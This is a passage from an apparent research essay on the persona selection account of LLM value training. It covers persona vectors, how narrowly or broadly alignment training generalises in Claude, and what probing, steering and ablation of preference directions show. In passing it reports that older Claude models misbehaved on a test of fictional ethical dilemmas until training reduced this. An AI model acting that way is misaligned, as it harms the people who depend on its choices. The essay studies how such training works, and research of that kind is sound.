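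The vectors for the DPO runs also appear to come from models that had already been through a value-neutral SFT stage, so only the SFT results are direct evidence about untuned base models. Even so, the forecasts support part of the selection account. The arrangement of values before training influences which other values move, and it was similar across the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. But this arrangement does not have to consist of characters. The effects of any training that reuses existing features would tend to spread along those features, whether they represent an honest person or a cautious style of writing.

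In a follow-up experiment, the researchers tested whether models return to their trained values after a message that violates them. They trained 64 copies of Qwen-3-8B, each on a random set of six values, and inserted such a message into each conversation. Models were more likely to return to their values when the six values had similar persona vectors, with a correlation of 0.43. The similarity of the values' written descriptions did not significantly predict whether models returned to them.

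### Broad and narrow effects of value training

Reports on Claude give mixed evidence on whether the base model already holds the preferences that tuning expresses. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not results on separate audits.

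However, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey raised this problem despite being one of the three people who proposed the persona selection model.

The selection account is consistent with both reports. Advice that explains why an action is wrong is evidence about the adviser's character, so training on it should affect behaviour in many situations. A good answer to a recognisable test question may only be evidence that the Assistant answers such questions well, just as insecure code written on request is no evidence of malice. This explanation is plausible, but it is easy to give once the results are known, and the account still needs a way to predict whether generalisation will be wide or narrow.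 Persona vectors are a start. They predict better than chance which values will move together, but not how far the effects of training will extend beyond familiar contexts.

Narrow effects fit construction more naturally, since a model might learn a new link between one kind of prompt and one kind of answer without changing its other responses. Both processes could operate in the same model, with broad training data shifting its character and repetitive data adding local rules. Behavioural results can't show which of these processes occurred, or whether both did, and as far as these findings go, neither report shows that the arrangement of values inside Claude changed.

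### Why having a direction is not the same as using it

Suppose that, at some layer, a base model's activation scores +1 for answer A and −1 for answer B on a preference direction. The later layers multiply this score by 0.1 and add the result to each answer's log-probability. The difference is 0.2, so if nothing else distinguishes the answers, the model gives A 55% of the time. Tuning then raises the multiplier to 2 without changing the scores. The difference becomes 4, and the model gives A 98% of the time. A probe would work equally well before and after tuning, but the direction would have had very little effect on the base model's choices.

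Galatolo and Beloucif found that a small model's activations contained information about which of two answers was better, but the model did not use it in its own answers. When they asked the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 3 0.6B to pick the better answer, it did no better than guessing, scoring 49.8% on Nectar. A probe on the same model's activations reached 75.3%. The model may have failed partly because it was poor at following the judging instructions.

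It is also unclear whose preference a direction in a base model's activations would represent. The model should predict a villain's choice when continuing a villain's speech, and a nurse's choice when continuing a nurse's diary. A direction could represent what the current character wants, what the text's author approves of, or how readers will react. Only the first would be the kind of preference that tuning might select, and a probe trained on people's ratings of answers can't distinguish between the three.

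Steering is better evidence than probing, but it can exaggerate a direction's normal role by pushing activations further than ordinary text does. Removing a direction tests whether the model depends on it. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same, even at the layer where steering controlled its choices almost completely. Removing random directions changed more choices. Either the model has other routes to the same choice, or removing one direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter.

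Evidence that a base model uses a preference direction would have to come from the model's own choices. A researcher could describe several characters in plain text, have the base model choose between tasks as each one, and find the direction that predicts those choices. If the model uses that direction, swapping only that component between two characters, at its natural strength, should make one character choose as the other would. If the same swap worked in the SFT and DPO checkpoints, and its effect on choices grew from each checkpoint to the next, that would be good evidence that tuning had strengthened an existing preference mechanism.
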